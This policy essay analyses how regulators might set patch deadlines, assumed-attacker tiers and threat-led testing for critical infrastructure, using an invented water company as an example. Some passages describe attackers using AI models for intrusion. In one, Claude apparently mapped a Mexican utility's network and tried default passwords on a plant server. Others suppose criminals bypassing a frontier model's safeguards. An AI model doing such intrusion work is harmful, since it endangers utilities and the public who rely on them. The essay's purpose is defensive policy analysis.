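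The code of practice would describe ways for operators to meet their legal duties. In February 2026, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the committee of MPs examining the Bill that compliance would depend on the ultimate security duties, and that the approaches in the codes "will not be the only approaches" (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate*). He offered to write to the committee about the legal interpretation and any relevant case law.

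The code's effect depends largely on who has to justify departing from it. A driver who ignores the Highway Code's advice doesn't automatically commit an offence, but a court can take that into account. If the cyber code worked like this and gave companies seven days to fix flaws under active attack, Northmere could still take longer over a pump controller, provided it could show that its temporary protection did the same job. A company that took a month to fix its login device would find the delay much harder to justify. If regulators treated the code only as advice, the seven-day limit would add little to what the NCSC already publishes.

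The minister's answer also limits what the code can do. An operator can always propose another approach to something in the code, so a minimum that allows no alternatives would have to go in the regulations.

MPs also disagreed about how often to review the law. The Bill provided for a report every five years. David Chadwick, a Liberal Democrat, proposed one every three years, the interval the EU set for NIS2, and called five years "a lifetime" in cyber security. Narayan pointed to the annual reports and to ministers' powers to act on urgent intelligence, and Chadwick withdrew the amendment. Peers defeated the government on the issue in October. Reviews of the law matter less if ministers keep the code up to date, but neither the annual report nor the five-year one obliges them to.

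### New York's letters on frontier models

A regulator can also raise its expectations without changing any rule. On 21 May 2026, the New York State Department of Financial Services sent two letters to the more than 3,000 banks, insurers and other firms it regulates. One advised their heads of information security about frontier AI models that speed up the discovery and exploitation of flaws. The other listed measures to consider whenever the threat is unusually high. The department meant firms to read the letters together, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026).

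*NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues, 2026) explains that the letters created no new legal requirements but did set out concrete steps. They relied on the department's cyber security regulation, which firms already had to follow. After 21 May, a bank could hardly tell an inspector that it had not known about frontier models, and the inspector could ask what it had done about the letter.

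The main advantage was speed. The letters went out only weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had alarmed the banking industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Law firms soon gave similar advice. Covington, for example, told clients to check that they had a defensible way of ranking flaws and could cope if AI tools found many in quick succession.

A letter is also weaker than a rule because firms must decide for themselves what "consider" requires, and a careless firm may decide that it requires very little. New York's letters had a fairly detailed regulation behind them. If Britain's Drinking Water Inspectorate wrote to water companies about what it now regards as prompt, the legal duty behind its letter would be the much vaguer "appropriate and proportionate". A letter would still be an easy way to start, because the Inspectorate could send one without waiting for the Bill.

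### Who has to justify the delay

Fixed deadlines are easy to enforce because an inspector needs only a log to check them. They also require less expertise from inspectors, which matters when skilled staff are scarce, and a security manager can use them to get money from the board. Outcome-based assessment requires both assessors and operators to be skilled. An inexperienced assessor, or an operator grading itself, can decide in good faith that a month was fast enough to fix a flaw.

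Another strong objection is that deadlines quickly become outdated. The 35-day cycle is the clearest example, but even a three-day deadline would not have been enough for PHP2Shell, which attackers tried to exploit four days before the patch came out. A deadline can also become a target. If the law allows 14 days, some operators will take all 14 when they could have patched in four.

Safety is the most serious objection, because an untested patch on a controller can stop the pumps that the rule is meant to protect. The usual answer is an exception like TSA's, but someone must then judge whether a patch would "severely" degrade operations, which brings back the judgement that fixed rules were supposed to remove.

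The two approaches therefore differ mostly in who has to make the argument. Under an outcome rule, the assessor has to show that Northmere was too slow, while under a fixed rule with exceptions, Northmere has to show that its delay was justified. The operator knows its equipment far better than the assessor does, so it makes sense for the operator to justify the delay. This works less well for small operators, which may have nobody who can write a convincing justification and might patch unsafely to avoid needing one.

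### Trying out a minimum on Northmere

Regulations could ban any control system that people can log in to from the internet with a default password. No operator could give a good reason for running such a system, and the ban doesn't depend on how fast attackers are, so it should stay useful much longer than a rule that sets a deadline.

Northmere might assume that it complies. But a contractor may once have connected a small pumping station through a mobile modem and left the manufacturer's password in place. A scan of Northmere's own internet addresses would miss the modem, because it uses the phone company's address. Northmere would have to check its phone bills or visit its sites to find it. A CAF assessment that relied on Northmere's inventory would probably miss it too, but the ban gives Northmere a reason to look for it.

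Once staff find the modem, they can easily change the password without stopping the pump. If the maker built in a password that nobody can change, they can unplug the modem and send a technician to the site when needed until they replace the equipment. This takes some staff time but doesn't put the water supply at risk.

The ban still wouldn't make Northmere much safer. Northmere could change the password to "Northmere1" and comply. The ban also wouldn't address its worst weakness, the pump supplier's permanent connection, if the supplier chose its own password. The ban is worthwhile, but it would mostly catch operators in the same state as the French supermarkets.

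A stricter minimum would allow remote access to control systems only through a login that the operator controls and monitors, with a second proof of identity, and only for agreed work. This would cover the supplier's connection, but if a pump failed at 3am, somebody at Northmere would have to switch the supplier's access on. Control room staff could do it if they had clear instructions, but an operator with unstaffed sites and no night shift would need to pay someone to be on call. I would therefore expect this rule to lead to more requests for exceptions than the password ban, though it would do far more good.

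A third possible minimum is a deadline of three days to fix or disconnect any internet-facing device with a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. If the warning came at 5pm on a Friday, Northmere's security staff would return at 8am on Monday with nine hours left, which is tight but possible with an emergency procedure. If no patch existed, Northmere could still comply by disconnecting the device. Disconnecting the login device would stop staff from working remotely but would not interrupt the water supply. The deadline would not cover plant equipment, for which Northmere would instead need tested temporary protection and a date for the permanent fix.

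The ban on default passwords and the rule on remote access could go in regulations, since neither contains a number that would need to change as attackers get faster. The three-day deadline would be better in the code of practice, where ministers could change it more easily. CISA's standard window was 14 days before June, according to TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*, and a three-day deadline may become outdated sooner than the 14-day one did.

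## Which attacker an operator must be ready for

Every security rule assumes something about the attacker, even if nobody has written it down. A three-day deadline for fixing a flaw makes sense only if attackers can exploit the flaw within days, and a ban on default passwords makes sense only if they can find the devices that have them. The assumed attacker is the one a rule expects an operator to withstand, defined by skill, resources and aims. Once a regulator describes this attacker in writing, operators can work out how much security is enough, and others can argue that the description is out of date.

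Choosing an assumed attacker means deciding who is responsible for what. This differs from making a threat forecast, such as the NCSC's that attackers will use AI against legacy technology at scale by 2028, which events will prove right or wrong. A regulator might accept that a foreign intelligence service could break into Northmere Water, the invented company from the earlier sections, and still decide that Northmere doesn't have to be able to keep it out.

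It is also different from a risk assessment, in which an operator works out what could go wrong in its own systems, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. The CAF does not clearly separate the two. Under the NCSC's indicators, an operator fails the outcome on risk management if its risk assessments are not based on a clearly defined set of threat assumptions, but the operator writes those assumptions itself. Northmere could assume that its attacker is an opportunist who tries a few common passwords, then carefully assess its risks on that basis. The regulator's profile is supposed to prevent this by setting a target from outside the operator.

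### The nuclear regulators' version

Engineers design a nuclear power station to survive an earthquake or flood of a stated size, called the design basis. Nuclear regulators also define the attacker a site must be protected against. This design basis threat describes the capabilities of insiders and outsiders who might try to steal nuclear material or sabotage a site, according to *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security. Governments first assess threats to the whole country, then use the results to write a design basis threat or a similar document called a representative threat statement, as the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) explains. The guide covers computer security as well as guards and fences.

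America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two design basis threats, one for sabotage and one for the theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*. The public regulation is fairly specific about physical attackers. It describes them as well trained and willing to die, possibly with an insider's help and a vehicle bomb. Its only description of a digital threat is "a cyber attack", with nothing on the attacker's skill, tools or patience. The NRC keeps the details from the public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has accounted for AI.

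Another American rule, from 1967, excuses nuclear plants from designing against attacks by enemies of the United States, including foreign governments, and leaves that defence to the state. Responsibility is harder to divide this way for cyber attacks, because the NCSC believes that states are behind most of those on British critical infrastructure.

The nuclear system also has an established way of responding when the threat changes. NRC staff routinely review the two threat statements and send advisories to selected plants. In Britain, the Nuclear Institute's industry guide *Vulnerability Assessment* recommends that a site carry out a new vulnerability assessment after events such as a change in the design basis threat. This works for a few dozen sites with armed guards and vetted staff with whom a regulator can share secrets. It would be much harder with hundreds of companies, many of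 them as small as Northmere.

### Four levels for industrial equipment

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for the security of industrial control systems, grades security by the type of attacker it should protect against. The table takes its definitions of the levels from ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles*, a white paper from an industry alliance that promotes the standards. The number of technical requirements for equipment at each level comes from ISASecure's *The Case for ISA/IEC 62443 Security Level 2 as a Minimum* (2024). These counts cover all kinds of component, so no single device has to meet every requirement.

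| Level | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; covers casual or accidental misuse | | | | 50 |
| 2 | Simple | Low | Generic | Low | 93 |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial systems | Moderate | 116 |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial systems | High | 122 |

The lowest level assumes no deliberate attacker. Level 2 adds 43 requirements, level 3 adds another 23, and level 4 adds only six more. The requirements for a pump controller meant to withstand a national intelligence service are therefore almost the same as those for one meant to withstand a moderately funded group. Any further protection has to come from how the owner designs and runs the plant.

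An owner can set a different target level for each part of a plant, then compare it with the level the equipment can support and the level the installed system achieves. Northmere might choose level 3 for the equipment that doses chlorine and level 2 for the sensors that measure reservoir depth. To help customers choose, the equipment maker Schneider Electric has matched the levels to types of attacker. Its *IEC 62443 Standard* puts criminals at level 2, hacktivists and terrorists at level 3, and states at level 4. It describes the criminals as isolated individuals with generic skills. This is the company's reading of the standard, but a water engineer might well rely on it.

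### Basic and enhanced

The NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework* (CAF) web page briefly describes the attackers that the CAF's two profiles are meant for. The basic profile is the target for every sector when facing attackers with "a basic level of attack capability", which typically means common attacks. An enhanced profile is specific to a sector and is for organisations that typically face more capable, better-resourced attackers who can mount more sophisticated attacks. Neither description covers how fast attackers work or how many operators they can attack at once.

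The UK government is more open about the limits of the lower tier in the profiles it uses for its own systems. It says that an organisation on the baseline profile might detect an attack only at a late stage, and might not detect a more sophisticated one at all and have to hear about it from somebody else. That risk was tolerable when intruders needed weeks to make progress, but it is less so if they need only a night, because a warning from outside would probably arrive after the damage.

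### The argument for changing the tiers

The case that these descriptions are out of date goes like this:

1. Regulators and standards bodies set an operator's defences in proportion to the attacker it is supposed to withstand.
2. Their tiers treat skill and resources as rising together.
3. AI supplies attackers with skill but doesn't require the resources that used to come with it.
4. So operators in a low tier now face attackers who are more capable than the tier allows for.

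Each step is partly right.

### Do defences follow the assumed attacker?

The IAEA tells governments that nuclear security measures should always correspond to the threat. IEC 62443 and the CAF profiles follow the same principle.

Other rules don't depend on who the attacker is. The American grid standards sort equipment by how much harm its failure would do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*, American policy has shifted from protecting individual sites towards making each one less critical, through back-up capacity, contingency plans and training. A town with two water sources is safer than a town with one, whoever is attacking. Measures like this don't go out of date when attackers improve, which is a good reason to spend money on them.

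Many organisations don't meet the requirements of their current tier. GovAssure reviewers found low maturity in basic controls across important British government systems, so requiring those systems to be ready for a capable attacker would have changed the target on paper and possibly little else. Rewriting the tiers matters most for operators that already meet them.

### Do the tiers tie skill to resources?

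The IEC definitions and the CAF both tend to treat an attacker's skill and resources as rising together. In the IEC definitions, means, resources, skills and motivation all stay level or rise from one row to the next, so no level describes an attacker who knows industrial systems but has little money. At the CAF's top grade, operators must understand what "capable and well-resourced" attackers could do, protect their supply chain against them, and check that their software makers do the same. The middle grade mostly refers to "common threats". An attacker who is capable but not well resourced falls somewhere between the two grades, and an assessor has to guess where.

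The tiers fitted imperfectly even before AI gave attackers much help. IT Brief Australia reports that authorities in several Western countries have described how pro-Russian hacktivists targeted operational technology, and it quotes a security specialist who says states were historically behind such incidents. Hacktivists don't need a state's skill to do this if the equipment is on the internet with a weak password.

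Assuming that skilled attackers also had resources used to be a reasonable simplification. Industrial expertise was expensive, because someone had to buy the equipment, learn how it worked and practise on it. An attacker with that expertise usually had money or an employer with money.

### Does AI supply skill without resources?

The model tests and the American water attacks described earlier support this, but the most useful case comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's materials, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examined more than 350 of them, mostly AI-written malicious scripts.

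The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and used Anthropic's Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that passed data between the office and the plant, identified its function, and flagged it as an important target. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems and no meaningful knowledge of them. Claude then read the manufacturer's documents, listed likely passwords, both defaults and ones connected with the utility, and tried them automatically on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the plant.

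Dragos was struck by how fast Claude worked. Claude identified the link to the plant within hours of the attacker getting into the office network, and it wrote and kept improving a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for use inside the network. But the techniques were familiar and publicly available. Dragos concluded that current models don't provide new ways to attack industrial systems, though they make it easier for an intruder to notice those systems. The company sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends it in the same article, but its finding that the attack relied on old techniques doesn't obviously help its sales.

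For the argument about tiers, the case is good evidence that AI can supply industrial knowledge but weaker evidence that it does so cheaply, because nobody knows who the attacker was or what resources it had. AISI's figures give some indication of the cost. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per successful attempt on Zero Energy, ten attempts on each of thirty companies would cost about $50,000. A ransomware group could afford that, though it would have to get round the model's safeguards or wait for a downloadable equivalent.

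AI also replaces some of the resources an attacker needs. Much of a well-funded group's advantage was that it could pay many people to do tedious work, and an agent now does much of that work. The premise therefore slightly understates the change, because a poorly funded attacker gains labour as well as skill.

### What stays scarce

Three things may still separate a small group from a state, and AI helps with them unevenly.

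Attackers need access, and AISI's tests show little about breaking in. But criminals can buy stolen passwords, and hand-off times between criminal groups have fallen, which suggests that this market works smoothly.

Intent also limits who attacks. Most criminals want money, and cutting off a town's water attracts the police and sometimes armies. AI changes how many of the people who want to do harm are able to, but not what people want. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people in the world could disrupt a water company and one in a hundred of them would, which makes ten attackers. If AI raises the number who could to 20,000 and the share stays the same, there would be 200. The share would probably fall, since many of the newcomers would be merely curious, but it would have to fall to one in 2,000 to cancel the effect.

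The need to understand the physical process is probably the most durable barrier to attackers. A model can learn from public manuals how a make of pump controller works, but not which of Northmere's pumps feed the hospital, how long the reservoir lasts without them, or at what point a safety device would activate. An attacker needs these details to cause serious and lasting harm on purpose, but could cause harm by accident without them. An intruder could find some of them in drawings and reports on Northmere's office network.

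### More attacks or worse attacks?

The tiers might still describe each attacker correctly if attackers mainly do familiar things more often, and Australia's figures suggest that they do. The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, warns in its *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2025-26* (2026) that AI is rapidly transforming the threat. It responded to 1,524 incidents in the year, up 21.6%, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). Incidents aimed at the federal government or critical infrastructure rose by a quarter, from 461 to 576. But incidents aimed at national security or systems of national significance fell from 50 to 23, and none of the 1,524 denied anyone access to an essential system.

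These figures count only the incidents that the agency responded to. It also sent almost 80% more warnings than the year before, and those warnings may have brought some of the extra incidents to light. The figures end in June 2026, before OpenAI released the models that solved AISI's hardest network. Australia may also have been lucky, since attackers affected water pressure in American towns over the following months.

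Even if attackers only become more numerous, the low tiers have a problem, because they describe one attacker and leave out the number of attempts. An operator with adequate protection against each attacker can be poorly protected against all of them together. Suppose Northmere stops 99 of every 100 serious attempts. With ten attempts a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. With fifty attempts by equally capable attackers, it is about 40%.

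Australia's risk review for 2025 warned that operators who concentrate on frequent, low-impact attacks may be unprepared for a catastrophic one, according to *Reliance on third-party providers highlighted as major critical infrastructure risk* (Pollock, 2025).

The conclusion therefore holds best for operators whose low tier relied on intruders failing to recognise the plant or not bothering to look for it, and whose office computers can reach the control systems. It is weak for an operator whose plant really is separate from its office computers.

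### Three criminals and a water company

Suppose three people have made a living from ransomware attacks on small firms. They have never seen a treatment works, but they have bypassed the safeguards on a frontier model. They buy a batch of stolen passwords, one of which belongs to Northmere's pump supplier.

It's unclear which tier they belong in. Their money puts them at IEC level 2, but with the model's help, their skills belong at level 3. Schneider Electric's table would put them at level 2 because they are criminals. Under the CAF, entry with a stolen password is surely a common attack, so the basic profile would cover them.

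In this first version of the story, the low tiers would have been enough if Northmere had met them. According to ISASecure, a level 1 controller may leave an idle remote session open indefinitely and let all the supplier's engineers share one account. A level 2 controller must be able to close idle sessions and tell one person from another. The problem is that the supplier's connection to Northmere already fails a CAF indicator that adequately covers this attacker.

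Now suppose Northmere has fixed the connection. The criminals trick the help desk into resetting a login at 5pm on a Friday, and the model spends the night exploring the office network. The low tier is not enough here, because it accepts just a buffer zone between the office and the plant, and Northmere has nobody on duty until Monday. In the past, three intruders like these would probably have locked the billing system and left, without knowing that the buffer was there or what was behind it. After Monterrey, Northmere can't count on that. An attacker there with the same skill and a chatbot found the equivalent server in hours, and failed because none of the attempted passwords worked.

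If the criminals get through, they still won't know how the treatment plant behaves. They would most likely lock the control room's computers and demand money, or change a few settings to prove they could. The harm then depends on whether Northmere's staff can run the pumps by hand.

It seems reasonable to require Northmere to notice this group before it gets from an office computer to the pumps, and to keep the water flowing if the group does reach them. Northmere wouldn't have to defeat a state team that has studied its waterworks for months and recruited one of its engineers. The existing tiers don't express either requirement clearly, because none of them includes an attacker who is skilled and quick but has little money.

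### Raising every tier

The simplest revision keeps the existing descriptions of attackers and requires more of every operator. Australia is moving in this direction. The *Independent Review of the SOCI Act* (2026), a review of its critical infrastructure law, welcomed proposed rules that included a compulsory move up to Maturity Level 2. In the Essential Eight, one of the frameworks Australian operators can choose, that level is meant to protect against attackers modestly more capable than those who use freely available tools. The government issued the new rules in June, and they apply from 2027 with grace periods, according to techpartner.news' *Australian government issues new critical infrastructure rules*. The rules are also meant to prepare operators for the risks of AI and quantum computing.

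ISASecure proposes something similar for industrial equipment. It wants owners and suppliers to treat level 2 as the minimum, because level 1 doesn't cover intentional attacks and such attacks are increasing. Its parent body runs the programme that certifies equipment to these levels, so it would gain from the change. Its reasoning is still sound, because it makes little sense to buy new controllers whose security assumes that nobody will attack them on purpose.

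The cost is much higher for existing equipment, because owners keep controllers for decades and a factory setting can't add a feature that the hardware lacks. Raising the requirement from the basic CAF profile to the enhanced one would also bring in measures that AI hasn't made more urgent, such as deeper checks on suppliers' ownership and nationality. Northmere might have to pay for all of it, along with the three or four extra staff it would need for round-the-clock cover. And if a regulator raises the tier without changing the description of the attacker, nobody can tell when to raise the tier again.

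### Describing skill separately from resources

A regulator could instead grade skill and resources on separate scales. AI companies already do something similar when they decide which models are dangerous, using criteria that don't depend on the attacker's wealth. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds that its members mostly ask whether a model would let people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or would carry out a whole attack by itself. Amazon's threshold, for example, refers to a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, who could use a model to find valuable new flaws.

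Even with AI, an attacker with few resources can't easily bribe an engineer, tamper with equipment in a factory, send someone to a pumping station or wait five years for the right moment. A regulator could therefore excuse small operators from defending against those tactics but still expect them to cope with an intruder who understands a pump controller.

Three grades of skill and three of resources would produce nine types of attacker, and a regulator would have to decide which CAF grades are needed against each. Adding just one tier, for an attacker with high skill and low resources, would be simpler and capture most of the benefit. A harder objection is that the skill grades might stop being useful. If AI gives every attacker expert knowledge, "generic skills" will soon describe nobody, and every tier will have to assume knowledge of industrial systems. The tiers would then differ only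 in money, patience and access to insiders. That may be the right result, but it would mean that even the smallest operator had to plan for an attacker with that knowledge.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, admits that thresholds such as "significant" help are ambiguous and leave developers to use their judgement. Its members also say little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, or about the combined effect of many novices. A regulator that copied their approach unchanged would have the same gaps.

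### Stating speed and scale

The remaining option is to write down how fast the attacker moves and how many operators it attacks at once. A revised basic profile for water companies might assume:

An operator must be ready for a small group with little money and no help from inside the company. The group understands common industrial equipment, can attack at any hour, and can turn access to one office computer into administrator rights overnight. It may attack many water companies in the same week.

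This description is more useful to an assessor than "basic capability". If the attacker works overnight, a company with nobody on duty would find it hard to justify a "partially achieved" rating for alerts. Because the description mentions many companies, the regulator would ask whether they all rely on the same emergency contractor. The phrase about inside help limits what Northmere has to spend.

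However, a stated attack speed will become outdated quickly. The time that OpenAI's models needed on AISI's hardest network fell by almost two thirds from one model to the next. "Overnight" will stay useful longer than a number of hours, because an operator with nobody awake is equally exposed to an attacker who needs one hour and one who needs ten. The description also relies on tests in which nobody was defending the network, so it might lead operators to buy protection against a faster attacker than they will ever meet. A single operator also has little control over the scale of attacks, so the regulator would have to address that itself.

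Publishing the description of the attacker tells real attackers little, since they already know how fast they can work. The UK government has a better case for restricting the list of grades behind each profile. It could publish the description and keep the grades restricted, so that the public would at least know what kind of attacker its water company is supposed to withstand.

The three approaches cost very different amounts. Rewriting a description is cheap, and most of the expense comes from the grades that regulators attach to it. For operators like Northmere, the best value probably comes from adding one skilled, fast attacker with little money to the basic profile, then raising requirements only for the outcomes that this attacker defeats. These are mainly detection at night, separating plant accounts from office accounts, and practice at running the plant by hand. A general increase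 is easier to justify for new equipment, where the extra features cost least.

### How often to look again

A better description will go out of date too, so regulators need a timetable for reviewing it, though the American experience shows that a timetable isn't enough. A presidential memorandum of April 2024 required federal agencies to update the cyber security plan for each of 16 critical sectors every two years. The agencies haven't done so, and some plans are more than ten years old, according to *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, 2026).

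Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, introduced a bill on 10 June 2026 to put the timetable into law. The *Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require CISA to update all 16 plans within a year of enactment, reassess them at least every two years, and send each one to Congress within 30 days. (The press release gives nine months for the first update.) The plans would have to cover attackers who use AI to break into operators' networks, as well as deepfakes and sabotage of the AI systems that operators use. An association of electrical manufacturers supports the bill.

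The bill would make out-of-date plans harder to ignore. But Nextgov/FCW's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* describes the plans as a playbook for government and industry, and the bill doesn't require anyone to state which attacker an operator must withstand. A new plan for the water sector could therefore leave a water company with no new duty. Two years between reviews is also a long time. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 34-fold in that time. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the present session ends in January 2027, Warner would have to introduce it again.

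Australia reviews the threat more often. On its *Risk assessments* page, the country's Critical Infrastructure Security Centre promises a review every 12 months of the issues that affected critical infrastructure during the year. *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 2026 edition, released in early November, moved AI from an "emerging technology risk" to a "dominant threat multiplier". According to Mills, the review concludes that AI gives attackers with little capability access to techniques that once took substantial resources and specialised knowledge. That conclusion is close to the third premise of the argument above, and it comes from a government that regulates operators. The review also treats AI-generated misinformation as a risk to infrastructure, because people who don't trust the authorities may ignore them in an emergency.

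But the Australian review is a national risk assessment of the past year. An operator can't be in breach of it. It can affect Northmere's Australian counterpart only if someone turns "threat multiplier" into a higher target, as the new rules partly do.

### What should prompt an early review

A fixed date could leave a regulator waiting 18 months after the facts had changed. The nuclear arrangement, in which a change in the threat leads to a new assessment, suggests adding triggers. The Frontier Model Forum advises AI companies to update their threat models when they get new threat intelligence, capability tests, security research or incident reports, and a regulator could draw on the same sources. For the basic profile, sensible triggers might include:

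- a model that anyone can download completes a government test on a defended network from outside it;
- investigators confirm that a small group without industrial experience reached an operator's control systems with AI's help;
- the NCSC announces that earlier risk analyses are out of date.

The last of these has already happened, in the NCSC's response to the Zero Energy results. The announcement did not formally change the profiles, and each regulator will decide whether to act on it.

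Triggers could go off too often. Operators need stable targets, particularly for equipment that they can replace only at an annual shutdown, and they would soon ignore a profile that changed with each new model. Regulators could reduce the problem by reviewing the profile whenever a trigger occurs but giving operators more time to make some changes than others. Northmere could change its help desk procedure within a month but might need three years to separate the plant's network from the office's. Its regulator would have to decide what Northmere must do in the meantime.

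## Testing against a realistic attacker

A regulator can describe an attacker accurately without knowing whether any operator could withstand that attacker. Northmere Water, the invented company from the earlier sections, might accept that it must expect a small, skilled group working overnight but not know whether its staff would notice them. Someone has to check, and the methods differ mainly in how much of a real attack they include.

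A paper assessment, such as most CAF assessments, relies on policies, records and interviews. In a vulnerability scan, the operator runs a program that checks every device it can reach for known flaws. In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system that the operator has chosen, often with the security staff's knowledge. In a threat-led test, specialists use intelligence about real attackers to imitate them in an authorised attack on live systems, and hardly anybody at the operator knows it is happening.

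| Method | What happens at Northmere | What it can prove | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper assessment | An assessor reads the pump supplier's contract and Northmere's login policy | Northmere has decided who is responsible for what | Staff don't follow the policy, or the records are wrong |
| Vulnerability scan | A program checks the remote login device and finds an old version | A known flaw is present | Whether anybody could use the flaw, and flaws that nobody has published |
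| Penetration test | Specialists break through the login device | A particular way in works | Ways in through other systems, and whether staff would notice |
| Threat-led test | Testers use the supplier's password on a Friday evening and head for the pumps | A whole attack works, and how long staff took to notice | Routes that the testers didn't try or weren't good enough to find |

According to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which sets the technical rules for mandatory threat-led tests in finance, penetration tests give useful detail about technical flaws but often cover one system in isolation. They don't show how an organisation's people, procedures and technology would cope together.

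With any of these methods, proving that a weakness exists is much easier than proving that none does. If testers reach Northmere's pumps, Northmere was vulnerable. If they fail, Northmere may be secure, or the testers may have run out of time or lacked a skill that next year's attackers will have. AI mostly affects how much confidence an operator can draw from a failed test attack.

### How a threat-led test works

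Financial regulators have the most experience with these tests. The Bank of England and Britain's other financial regulators have run the CBEST scheme since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. Regulators usually choose which firms to test, but a firm can volunteer. Regulators can also ask for a test after an incident to check that the firm has dealt with the causes.

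The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes a similar method, TIBER-EU, which national authorities can choose to adopt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) then made testing compulsory, requiring significant banks to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). Banks can use TIBER-EU as guidance on how to comply, but only DORA and its technical rules are legally binding (ECB, 2025).

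The schemes follow much the same steps. A European test begins when the authority notifies the bank. The bank sets up a control team of a few senior people to manage the test. They keep it secret from everyone else, including the staff whose job is to detect the attack, because staff who knew would be more alert than usual. The bank has six months to propose which critical functions the test will cover, and its board must approve the choice. For each system, the control team sets at least one "flag", or goal, such as being able to alter payment records.

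The control team also hires an intelligence company and a team of testers. An external testing team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other people with two years each.

The intelligence company spends about four weeks finding out who might attack this bank and what those attackers could learn about it. It then proposes scenarios, and the head of the control team picks at least three. One can involve a fictional attacker who seems likely to emerge, but the others must imitate existing threats.

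The attack on the bank's live systems lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers collect information, break in and move towards the flags while trying to stay hidden. They report to the control team every week. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so they can still try the later stages. The head of the control team can suspend the test if it endangers the bank's services. Testers must not deliberately interrupt a critical function or destroy equipment without permission.

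The control team tells the defenders about the test only after the attack is over. Within ten weeks, testers and defenders replay the attack together, comparing what the testers did at each step with what the defenders saw. The bank then writes a plan for fixing each weakness, which explains its cause and names who is responsible for the fix.

Tests have no pass or fail result, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025). This is sensible, because a bank that feared a fine would prefer easy scenarios and might warn its staff. In Britain, the testing company also assesses how well the firm detects and responds to attacks, and the regulator oversees the fixes.

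If testers reach the payment system with a leg-up, such as a login from the control team, the bank learns what an intruder could do inside but not how hard it is to get in. Tests on AISI's simulated networks have the same limitation because the models started inside.

### What the British tests have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests of banks, insurers and other important financial firms. The testers used 469 successful tactics, an average of 36 per firm. Many of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had unpatched or inconsistently configured computers. In others, staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders. Some help desks did little or nothing to check who was calling, and some alerts were too poorly tuned to catch the testers early. Firms also failed to separate important systems from each other.

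The testers most often imitated states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Their most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or an insider. Northmere would face a situation similar to the supplier scenario if someone stole its pump supplier's password.

The Bank doesn't publish how many tactics failed, how many firms had each weakness or how often testers needed help, so we can't use the 469 tactics to estimate how likely a real attacker would be to succeed. But skilled testers still found plenty of ordinary weaknesses at some of the best-funded organisations that any British regulator supervises, and a water company would probably do no better in such tests.

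The same firms assessed the maturity of their own threat intelligence, and their scores were above target in every area. This doesn't contradict the test results, because a firm can have good intelligence and bad passwords. But a regulator would have learned little from the scores about how a firm would fare against the testers.

Disappointingly, basic weaknesses still turn up after more than a decade of CBEST. Regulators wrote that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences, according to American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*. This may be because testers use the easiest route in, so a firm could improve a great deal and still be breached through whatever easy route remained. Another explanation, which the Bank of England favours, is that firms fix the specific flaw but not its cause. For example, a bank might change the passwords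 in one spreadsheet without giving staff a better place to keep them.

### Duties outside finance

Few other essential services face a comparable duty. An ordinary penetration test would be enough even for the CAF's top grade on vulnerability management. Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, has run a voluntary scheme modelled on CBEST. A country that adopts TIBER-EU can extend it to telecoms and utilities but does not have to.

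The North American grid standards set a firmer timetable. Owners of high-impact and medium-impact systems must assess their vulnerabilities at least every 15 months, though they can do this on paper. Owners of high-impact systems must also run an active assessment at least every 36 months where technically feasible, either in a test environment or on live equipment if they minimise the risk. The standard doesn't require assessors to imitate an attacker or keep the exercise secret. American pipeline operators must include methods such as penetration testing in their assessment programmes, but they propose the details themselves.

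Nuclear power comes closest to testing against a realistic attacker. Congress requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to evaluate security at each American nuclear power station at least every three years, and the evaluation must include a mock attack by an armed team. The team plays the design basis threat, the attacker a station must be able to defend against. The exercise mainly tests guards, fences and doors, so a station could do well without learning much about the security of its networks.

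Northmere could therefore meet all its current duties without finding out how its staff would handle a live intruder. Ministers could change this through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill's code of practice, perhaps starting with the operators whose failure would affect the most people.

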